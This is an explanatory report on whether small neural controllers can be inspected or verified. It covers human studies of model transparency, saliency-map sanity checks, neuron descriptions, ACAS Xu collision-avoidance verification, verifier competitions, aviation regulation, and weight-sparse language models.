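The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not see it. The same thing happened in the second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth.

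Seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model. In the fourth, it was no longer a disadvantage when participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the odd input. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were also the worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

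These participants were members of the public judging one case at a time, so they were more like a safety driver watching a car than an engineer auditing its controller. A safety driver has much less time to think than they did, and displaying the controller's workings might therefore do more harm in a car than it did here. Warnings about unusual inputs seem more useful.

The researchers' own work is a better example of auditing. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because they noticed the large weight on bathrooms when they read the formula, and they write that this would have been harder with a black box. Being able to read the model helped experts find a fault in advance, but made it harder for the public to notice that fault when it occurred.

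### Judging whether a system is safe

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a task closer to a safety audit. Participants read rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid against opponents that never moved. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how quantities may change over time. A rule might require a robot to stay at least two squares from an opponent for the first 20 steps. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules.

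The 62 participants judged 30 cases each and got 45% right on average. Half of the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve the rules they saw, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the robots to lose. In a real audit, this would mean approving unsafe systems. Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

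People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better. Neither the complexity of the rules nor their format (formula, English text or decision tree) made a significant difference. In the driving test, however, a tree was easier to use than a network. The two results are compatible because a person calculating one command follows a single path through the tree, while a person judging a set of rules has to consider everything they allow. An auditor who wants to know whether a controller is safe has to consider everything its rules allow and also work out how the machine will move.

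Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret such specifications. None had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance through active learning, in which students work through problems themselves. The paper's full title describes the logic as "still tricky" even when people show their work.

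### Neuron activity that follows the road

Research on small steering networks mostly uses numerical measures instead of human readers. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) trained nine kinds of recurrent network to keep a simulated car in its lane. Each had 19 neurons, all connected to one another. For each neuron, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the network's steering commands on a 1-kilometre drive, ignoring its sign.

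The LTC and two versions of its relative, the LRC, had the highest average correlations, between 0.65 and 0.77 in summer and winter. The other six designs, including the LSTM, averaged between 0.32 and 0.53. Farsang and Grosu treat a high correlation as a sign that the network is interpretable, because it means the neurons' activity follows the shape of the road.

But the steering command has to follow the road if the car stays in its lane, so any neuron that strongly and directly influences steering will tend to follow the road too. This can make a high correlation misleading. Suppose a controller has two neurons, one active (with a value of 1) only in left bends and the other only in right bends, and the steering command is the first minus the second. If left bends, right bends and straight road are equally common, each neuron has a correlation of 0.87 with the steering. If both neurons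 instead carry half the steering command, their correlations are 1. This second controller scores higher, although its neurons have no separate roles and reading them gives no information beyond the command.

The measure can also undervalue the neuron an inspector would most want to know about. If a neuron becomes active only when the car is about to leave the road, its correlation with steering on a good drive will be close to zero.

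Farsang and Grosu chose 19 neurons partly because the other designs became less interpretable when given more neurons to match the LRC's number of parameters. They suggest that a small network has to learn more meaningful features per neuron. That may be true, but a small network also has fewer neurons available for anything other than steering, so the correlation would probably be higher whether or not people found the network easier to understand.

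On recorded driving, the LSTM had a lower average error than the LTC, 0.145 against 0.181, but a much lower correlation. The correlation measure therefore detects a real difference between the designs beyond accuracy. In the 2024 ablation, sparse wiring raised correlation about as much as liquid neurons did. Neither study tested whether people could predict the steering of the high-scoring networks any better.

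### What saliency maps can show

The simplest way to make a saliency map is to calculate, for each pixel, how much a network's output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Engineers can then check, for example, whether a steering network responds to the edge of the road or to a tree beside it.

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it can't learn any real relationship between them. A useful map should change in both cases. Maps of plain gradients with respect to pixel brightness passed, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same maps as before.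 Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image, which people readily mistake for evidence that the network is using sensible features.

VisualBackProp, which both the original developers and Farsang and Grosu used, can't pass the first test for the controller because it doesn't use the 19 neurons. Two controllers attached to the same front end would get identical maps for the same image, even if a strong response to the road's left edge made one steer right and the other steer left, off the road.

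The maps still give some information about the whole system. Farsang and Grosu point out that the recurrent part and the image layers train together, so the recurrent part influences what the image layers learn. In their maps, the LSTM's front end responded to irrelevant parts of the image, while most of the other front ends responded mainly to the road. In winter the focus generally moved to the roadside.

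Other methods start from the output and work backwards through the whole network, so their maps do depend on the controller. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) use one of these methods in *Driving the Wrong Way* and give several reasons its maps "may be deceptive". A feature may represent the weather or the lighting, which doesn't correspond to any particular patch of the image, or the layout of an entire scene. In one of their networks, the structure of the image layers also tended to produce high values in the centre of the image, which could hide the real pattern.

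### Trees that describe single neurons

Wang and colleagues tried to describe each neuron in compact robot controllers in words that people could read. They recorded a neuron's activity while the controller was running, along with the robot's true state, such as a car's speed and its distance from the lane's centre. They then fitted a decision tree, at most three tests deep, to predict the neuron's activity from the state. Each path through the tree describes one behaviour. For example, the neuron might be strongly active when the car is right of centre and pointing further right.

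Their main measure is how much more the most informative neuron's activity reveals about each behaviour than the next-best neuron's does. A high value suggests that neurons have separate jobs, which the correlation with steering can't show. The researchers also counted the paths in each tree, their length and the number of new terms, because Lage and colleagues had found that length and new concepts slow readers down.

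The study compared six kinds of network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a simulated robot run, and keeping a simulated car in its lane. The neural circuit policy (NCP) did best on most measures. In driving, its score for separate jobs was 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the others. On the running robot, its trees needed 2.7 new terms on average, while the others needed about 4. Three of the networks, including the NCP, drove the whole course without a crash, so the NCP scored better for readability without driving measurably worse.

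These results depend on the trees being good descriptions, and often they weren't. The researchers used each neuron's activity to infer which conditions should hold, then checked those conditions against the true state. For the NCP, the conditions were true 47% of the time on the pendulum, 59% on the running robot and 60% in driving. The other networks mostly did worse. These figures are low for yes-or-no conditions, and someone relying on the descriptions to work out what the car was doing would often be wrong.

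The study also had no human participants. It found that networks with more separate jobs tended to have shorter trees, but both measurements come from the same trees, so some agreement is unsurprising. A short tree also may not mean a simple neuron. If a neuron responds to something outside the researchers' list of states, the tree may have nothing to split on and end up very short. One neuron in the driving NCP produced no tree.

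The best evidence comes from switching neurons off. The researchers suspected from the trees that three of the driving NCP's eight command neurons mattered little to staying in lane. Two mostly followed the car's speed, and the third was the only one without a tree. When the researchers removed each neuron in turn, the car drove at least 97% of the course without crashing if the missing neuron was one of those three, and between 3% and 29% if it was one of the other five.

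Here people used a description of a network to predict what would happen if they changed it, and they were right all three times. The original developers mapped neuron activity on the test track but reported no such check. Removing neurons showed which ones the car needs, but not whether the descriptions of the five important ones are correct. Testing those descriptions would require predicting how the car would go wrong without each neuron, for example by drifting left in right-hand bends. A network this small can also be fragile, since losing any one of those five neurons made the car crash early.

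### Extracting readable features from a large model

Motzkus and Bernhard's study, from July 2026, starts with a large driving model and looks for readable parts inside it. They mainly studied GTRS, a camera-based model that gives each of many possible paths separate scores for avoiding collisions, making progress, obeying traffic lights and so on. It then chooses the path with the best result. Their method has five steps:

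1. Choose a layer just before the scoring, where the model has combined its information about the scene.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the layer's activity from a list of learned features. In the version they chose, there are 256 features, and at most 64 are active at a time.
3. Label the features by looking at the images that activate each one most, grouping similar features, and making saliency maps for single features.
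4. Find out which features affect which scores. The resulting map of connections is called a circuit.
5. Switch off features that seem to cause bad driving and measure the result.

In step 4, a quick estimate first narrows down the candidates:

effect of a feature on a score ≈ slope × (feature's value − its average value).

The slope is the rate at which the score changes when the feature increases slightly. If a feature has a value of 3, an average of 1 and a slope of 0.2, the estimated effect is 0.4. For the features with the largest estimates, the researchers then replaced each feature's value with its average and measured the actual change in the score.

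Inspection revealed things that would be hard to learn from driving tests. Several features that responded to a car ahead affected all the scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The model had apparently learned that a car close in front often means a junction, so its traffic-light score depended partly on the presence of other cars. In a second model, iPad, removing the rear camera's images made no difference to the features, so that camera seemed to contribute nothing.

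The researchers then switched off three features that seemed to have a bad influence on several scores. They measured the result on NAVSIM, a benchmark that evaluates planned paths in recorded scenes:

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

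The car drove more safely and made less progress. The edited model also scored higher overall than the original model, which had no autoencoder and scored 0.524. This is a practical success for reading a large model, because the researchers improved it without retraining it.

The gain may not come entirely from understanding those three features. When one autoencoder was replaced with another of the same type, with every feature left on, the overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The study doesn't report the effect of switching off three other features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement any similar disturbance might produce by making the car more cautious.

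Autoencoders also imitate the original imperfectly, a weakness Rudin saw in all after-the-fact explanations. One version reproduced 98% of the variation in the layer's activity, but the model's overall score fell by a fifth when it drove with the imitation. Motzkus and Bernhard add that many features have no clear meaning and that a complete dictionary of them is generally not feasible.

A small controller is easier to inspect because an inspector can list and remove every neuron. Wang and colleagues' driving NCP had only 30 neurons, and they could test all eight command neurons by letting the car drive without them. But those neurons received 1,280 unnamed features from the image layers, and the neuron-removal test did not explain these features. Motzkus and Bernhard worked on a layer that already combines what the cameras show, so they could find a feature for "car ahead" and look at the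 images that triggered it. Engineers could use the same method on the image layers that feed a small controller, but they would then depend, for most of the system, on the after-the-fact analysis that small controllers were meant to make unnecessary.

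## What can be proved about small controllers

Proof is the only one of the three meanings of "auditable" that a computer can check on its own. A program called a verifier tries to prove that a network has a property, such as "the steering command never exceeds 0.7", for every input in a given range, or to find an input that violates it. A controller might be small enough to verify even if nobody can follow how it works. The most studied example is a set of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions.

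### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Before using a neural network, its designers scored each advisory in 120 million situations, which produced a table of 600 million numbers. Seven quantities define each situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude, and the previous advisory.

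Anyone can look up an entry in such a table, but the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers reduced it by a factor of 180. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that this is too much for existing certified aircraft computers, and that certifying new ones is slow and expensive. They wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes disagreed with the table about the best advisory in more than 6% of situations, while a 2.4-megabyte neural network disagreed in 2%.

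That network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, which is too slow for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within a second. The researchers therefore split the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of nine altitude timings and five previous advisories, and trained a small network on each part. Only one of the 45 networks has to run in each situation.

The public version of these networks, which became a standard test for verifiers, has 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. Counting one weight per connection and one constant per neuron, each network has

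(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 300 + 12,750 + 255 = 13,305 parameters.

All 45 together have 598,725, or about 599,000. Julian and colleagues' own networks were slightly smaller, with 45 neurons per layer.

The first small networks were less safe than the table because of how they were trained, not because of their size. In 10 million simulated encounters, they had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, while the table had 1.47. Julian and colleagues then changed the training but kept the networks the same size. They removed an abrupt penalty from the scores that the networks had to learn, added it back afterwards with a formula, and accounted for some adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The rate fell to 1.45, slightly below the table's, although the networks still reversed the direction of a turn a little more often than the table did.

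### Two linear cases per neuron

Nobody could follow all 13,305 parameters, but each hidden neuron does something simple. It adds up its weighted inputs and applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive total unchanged (the neuron is "on") and replaces a negative one with zero (the neuron is "off"). The output is a linear formula in both cases. If a verifier fixes every neuron as on or off, the whole network becomes one linear formula, and standard methods can check the property.

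Take a controller with one input x, between −1 and 2, and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, x − 1). Its output is a − b, and the property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1. There are four cases:

| a | b | Inputs in this case | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x up to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | x from 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | x from 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | – |

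A proof must show that a property holds in every case that can occur. But each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 hidden neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem of verifying such properties is NP-complete, and every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Many cases, like the one in the last row of the table, can't occur, and a verifier can often rule out huge numbers of them at once. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, starts by treating each neuron's input and output as separate numbers, so the output may not match what the neuron would compute from the input. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and considers a neuron's two cases separately only after repairing that neuron five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of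 values each neuron can take. If that range is entirely positive or entirely negative, only one case is left. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons into cases was often enough to settle the rest.

They wrote ten properties and checked each on between 1 and 45 of the ACAS Xu networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. Three of the properties show what such statements look like:

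- In certain situations with the intruder directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested.
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Reluplex proved this for the one network tested.
- If the aircraft are far apart in altitude and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network either repeats it or advises "clear of conflict". Reluplex found a counterexample, a real disagreement with the original table, which retraining was meant to fix.

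The other 35 counterexamples all concerned one property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The property was at fault, and a verifier can only check the properties people write down.

The proofs were also slow. Proving the first property for 41 networks took 110 hours in total. Katz and colleagues said that Reluplex's answers were not fully guaranteed, because it rounds numbers as it calculates.

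### A correct decision and a safe flight

Each of these properties concerns one decision by one network. A flight involves a long series of decisions, and the aircraft moves and the system switches between networks along the way. A network could output a turn command every time an intruder is ahead and still do so too late.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A near-collision meant that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. Their method works backwards from the near-collisions:

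1. Round all positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so that the networks can receive only a limited number of different inputs.
2. Divide all possible near-collisions into cells. The first grid gave 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
4. Run the networks on those earlier situations, and keep the ones in which they would have given the advisory that leads into the cell.
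5. Repeat until no earlier situation is left, which proves that the cell can't be reached, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart. That is the limit of the system's range, so the result is a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

The search usually found such an encounter in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters on the original system, without rounding, the aircraft still nearly collided. In one, a slow aircraft turned as soon as the intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect the jump was the cause.

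Reluplex had proved 130 properties of these networks. The proofs may all be correct, but together they don't show that a flight will be safe.

Simulations would have missed many of the failures. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in earlier safety tests. A batch averaged about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when altitudes changed, so nearly all the batches with changing altitudes contained none. The fastest aircraft in those rare simulated failures flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964.

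The method can also prove safety. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they ruled out a near-collision in all 3.7 million cells within 32 minutes. This proof applies to a system that rounds its inputs, so a real aircraft would have to round its measurements in the same way.

For this kind of proof, having few inputs matters far more than having few parameters. The method runs the networks without examining their parameters, so it would also work for much larger ones. But it needs few inputs, because the number of cells multiplies with each one. With ten grid values per input, five inputs give 100,000 combinations, while the 46,800 numbers in one image from the 2020 steering system would give 10 to the power of 46,800.

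### Following a controller forwards in time

Another approach, reachability analysis, starts with all the states a machine might be in and calculates which states it could reach after each step. If R(t) is the set of possible states at step t, then R(t+1) contains f(x, π(x)) for every x in R(t). Calculating these sets exactly takes too much computation even for simple systems, as *ReachLipBnB* (2022) notes, so almost all methods replace each set with a simpler shape that contains it.

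The extra space can build up quickly. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the lane's centre on either side, and at each step the controller moves it halfway back, so its position is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), with u(t) = −0.5x(t). The true range halves every step. But a crude verifier that bounds x and u separately puts x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the next position between −1.5 and 1.5. After five steps, the car is within about 3 centimetres of the centre, but the verifier can prove only that it is within 7.6 metres, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe. Better methods keep track of how u depends on x, which is easier when the network is small. *Efficient Neural Hybrid System Learning and Transition System Abstraction for Dynamical Systems* (2024) also notes that having fewer layers and neurons makes these calculations easier.

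Liquid time-constant (LTC) networks are harder to verify than their size suggests. Their sigmoids are curved, so a neuron doesn't split into two linear cases. The verifier has to track the controller's internal state as well as the vehicle's, which adds 19 numbers for the 2020 steering network. One second of driving with that network takes about 45,500 sigmoid calculations, and a verifier would have to bound each one.

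*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020) calculated reachable sets for an LTC network balancing a pole on a cart. Its method encloses all possible motions in a tube, using the overlap of balls and ellipsoids to keep the tube narrow, and it outperformed several earlier tools. The tube shown for the LTC controller ends at t = 0.35, about a third of a second if time is in seconds, which is too short to show that the pole stays up. According to the paper, guaranteed bounds are still a problem over long periods for systems with many dimensions and a mixture of fast and slow changes. It suggests statistical methods as a complement. *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020) uses such methods to give guarantees that hold with a stated probability rather than with certainty.

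It is much easier to prove that the controller's own state stays within limits, as it does in an LTC network, but a controller with this property can still drive a car off the road. *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control* (2024) proves similar limits for a related network that controls groups of machines. Under certain conditions on that network's parameters, every state value that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

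### What verifiers can settle now

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) by proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108.

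The leading tools enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines and carry these bounds through the network. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tools split a neuron into its two cases, or the input range into smaller pieces, and compute the bounds again. Graphics processors can handle many pieces at once.

ACAS Xu is no longer a hard test of single decisions. Three tools settled all 186 of its problems, finding that the property held in 139 and failed in 47. The third-placed tool, PyRAT, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 problems. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of its first property.

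The table shows how the winner did on seven sets of problems:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image recognition, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Taxiing an aircraft by camera | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
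| Image recognition, CIFAR-100 pictures | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Image recognition, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove properties of it. The VGGNet16 problems only involve checking whether slight changes to one picture could change its label, and such small changes probably don't switch most neurons on or off. Another set of problems in the competition uses networks rewritten so that more of their neurons can switch within the input range. The rewritten networks give the same outputs as the originals, but their properties are harder to prove. The transformers are small, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other problems.

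Claims about perception can be hard to prove, or false. On 45 problems about recognising traffic signs in slightly altered images, the winning tool found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

The two sets with the smallest networks are the most relevant to inspectable controllers, because they concern behaviour over time. A safety certificate is a function that marks some states as safe. Every marked state must meet the safety requirements, and one step under the controller must always lead from a marked state to another marked state. If both conditions hold and the model of the machine's motion is correct, a machine that starts in a marked state will stay safe indefinitely. A verifier therefore has to check only a single step. The winner confirmed six certificates and refuted six.

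The quadrotor problems use a similar idea. The task is to determine whether an energy-like quantity keeps falling until the quadrotor settles, and the winner proved that it does in 68 of the 80 cases. The quadrotor moves in only two dimensions, and a small neural network approximates its laws of motion, so the result applies to a real machine only as far as that network is accurate. Eschmann and colleagues' 2,084-parameter drone controller is about as small as these networks, but it would probably be much harder to verify because it has 22 inputs and a memory of 16 numbers.

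The taxiing problems suggest a way to verify controllers that use cameras. An image-generating network feeds its images to the controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that vary the scene, so the verifier has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply to puddles or a low sun if the generator never draws them.

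Verifiers also make mistakes. The winner gave one incorrect answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting that a property has been proved means trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other programs can check.

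### What aviation regulators ask for

Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in safety-critical certified aircraft systems would be unprecedented. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, published its first proposed rules for AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on earlier guidance for machine learning.

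EASA's proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It sets out a general framework, which EASA planned to apply to particular areas of aviation in a second proposal in 2026.

In a discussion paper for a meeting of aviation authorities, EASA defines AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". The evidence includes defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, and controls on the quality of the training data. The list requires neither a model that a person can read nor a formal proof. A controller's small size would therefore not in itself count as evidence, though it might make the evidence easier for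 developers to produce. Assurance is one part of EASA's framework, which also covers human factors and ethics.

A proof could still count as part of the verification evidence. EASA and the aerospace company Collins published a joint report in 2023 on using formal methods for machine learning. Collins has also supplied the competition with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. These networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, and seven tools settled all 62 problems about them.

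To use a proof in this way, engineers have to express the operational domain in numbers. This is straightforward for ACAS Xu, whose domain is a range of distances, angles and speeds. It is much harder for a camera-based controller, because nobody has exactly defined the images that "a dry road in daylight" could produce. Most of the evidence for such a controller has to come from tests.

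## Whether general AI systems could be kept small enough to inspect

General AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, do tasks that their developers never listed in advance. A person reading one parameter per second without a break could read all 1,833 parameters of a 19-neuron steering controller in about half an hour. Reading a billion parameters would take about 32 years, and many language models have far more than that. The small-controller strategy would work for general systems only if a much smaller network could do the same tasks, or if people could inspect a large network without reading most of it.

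### The space that facts take up

A general system needs a lot of knowledge, and storing knowledge takes parameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on facts in a fixed form, like (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), to calculate how many bits the facts contained. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The models could store at most about 2 bits per parameter, and rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not lower that limit. By that estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

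Later estimates are somewhat higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter and cites a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 for GPT-style models. A capacity of 3.6 bits would nearly halve the minimum size of a model with a given amount of knowledge, but a model that knew as much as an encyclopedia would still be far too large to read.

The minimum number of parameters a network needs is the amount of knowledge it must store, in bits, divided by the bits each parameter can hold. Matching 195 countries to their capitals takes about 195 × log₂ 195, or 1,500 bits, if the network already has all the names. At 2 bits per parameter, that is about 740 parameters, or 40% as many as the steering controller has. An inspector who read one parameter per second for a full working year (40 hours a week for 48 weeks) would get through about 7 million. A network of that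 size can hold about a thousandth as much knowledge as the 7-billion-parameter model.

This argument applies only to facts stored inside the network. A system could instead look facts up in a database, whose entries people can read and correct one at a time, as they could with the original ACAS Xu table. The network would still have to understand questions, find the right entries and reason about them. Estimates of bits per parameter don't show how many parameters those tasks require.

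### Large networks with few connections

People could inspect a network without reading all of it if each behaviour depended on a small part that they could find. This is usually not the case in ordinary language models, because a single neuron responds to many unrelated things and a single concept is spread over many neurons. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to prevent this by training transformers, the standard design for language models, in which most parameters are zero. A zero removes a connection, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

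The researchers trained the models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in Python code. After each training update, they kept only the largest parameters in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept all the parameters at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and similar units, called a circuit, that could reach a target error while all other units were frozen at their average values. The target error corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

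Circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well. The sparse circuit for closing quotations has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies its type, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

The researchers used another circuit to predict where the model would fail. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It tracks this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and that a stray open bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both inputs made the model choose the wrong ending, and the long list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is a stronger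 demonstration of inspection than most work on small steering networks, because the researchers correctly predicted failures in the complete model from reading a mechanism inside it.

But each of the three circuits that the team studied closely took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple. The team's description of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 units with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without already knowing which task to look for.

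The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, so a developer with a fixed budget would get a much weaker model. Enlarging a model while keeping the same number of nonzero parameters made it more capable and easier to read, because training could choose among more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and even 10 million would take nearly four months to read. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists both the computation and the size as obstacles.

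The circuits may also not describe what the models really do. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. Drori then tried the extraction method on a nonsense task, where the "right" next word was *is* after a male name and *when* after a female one. The method produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, while the real task of choosing *he* or *she* needed about 10 units. Some saliency maps have a similar weakness, since they look convincing even for networks with random parameters.

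A test on new sentences was more worrying. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be *him*, to match the first name. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, where choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name also gives the right answer. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost never right. Someone using those circuits to predict the model's behavior would have wrongly expected it to fail on these sentences.

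Drori blames the extraction method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. Part of the problem may also come from a change Drori made, setting the removed units to zero instead of to their averages. Using averages might have given more accurate circuits, but with around 100 units even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each parameter matters, rather than studying circuits. They set a parameter to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the parameter only where the rule applied recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most a quarter. For example,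 one parameter matters at the Python keywords *import* and *from*.

In OpenAI's sparse model, the most readable one tested, only 15% of the sampled nonzero parameters had a rule that reliably predicted when the parameter mattered on new text. The figure was 0.4% for an ordinary 70-million-parameter language model. Sparsity itself seems to account for much of the difference, because in a pair of models with the same architecture, the sparse one scored 9.6% and the dense one 1.5%. The true shares may be higher, since the rules could refer only to nearby words and not to meaning. Even a reliable rule doesn't show what a parameter contributes to the calculation.

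Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce performance less than removing connections does. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons in its main processing block, but only the 8 most active contribute at any moment. As a test of readability, a language model described 100 of these neurons, then used the descriptions to judge which pieces of text would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted the stories equally well and 50% for guessing.

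The dense model needed an eighth as many neurons to reach that performance. For 14 of 15 sentences, Korznikov and colleagues also reproduced the model's prediction almost fully with at most 50 neurons, and typically with 12. But each of these circuits explains only one prediction in one sentence. Following a single decision is much easier than knowing everything the system might do, as with a decision tree of a thousand nodes.

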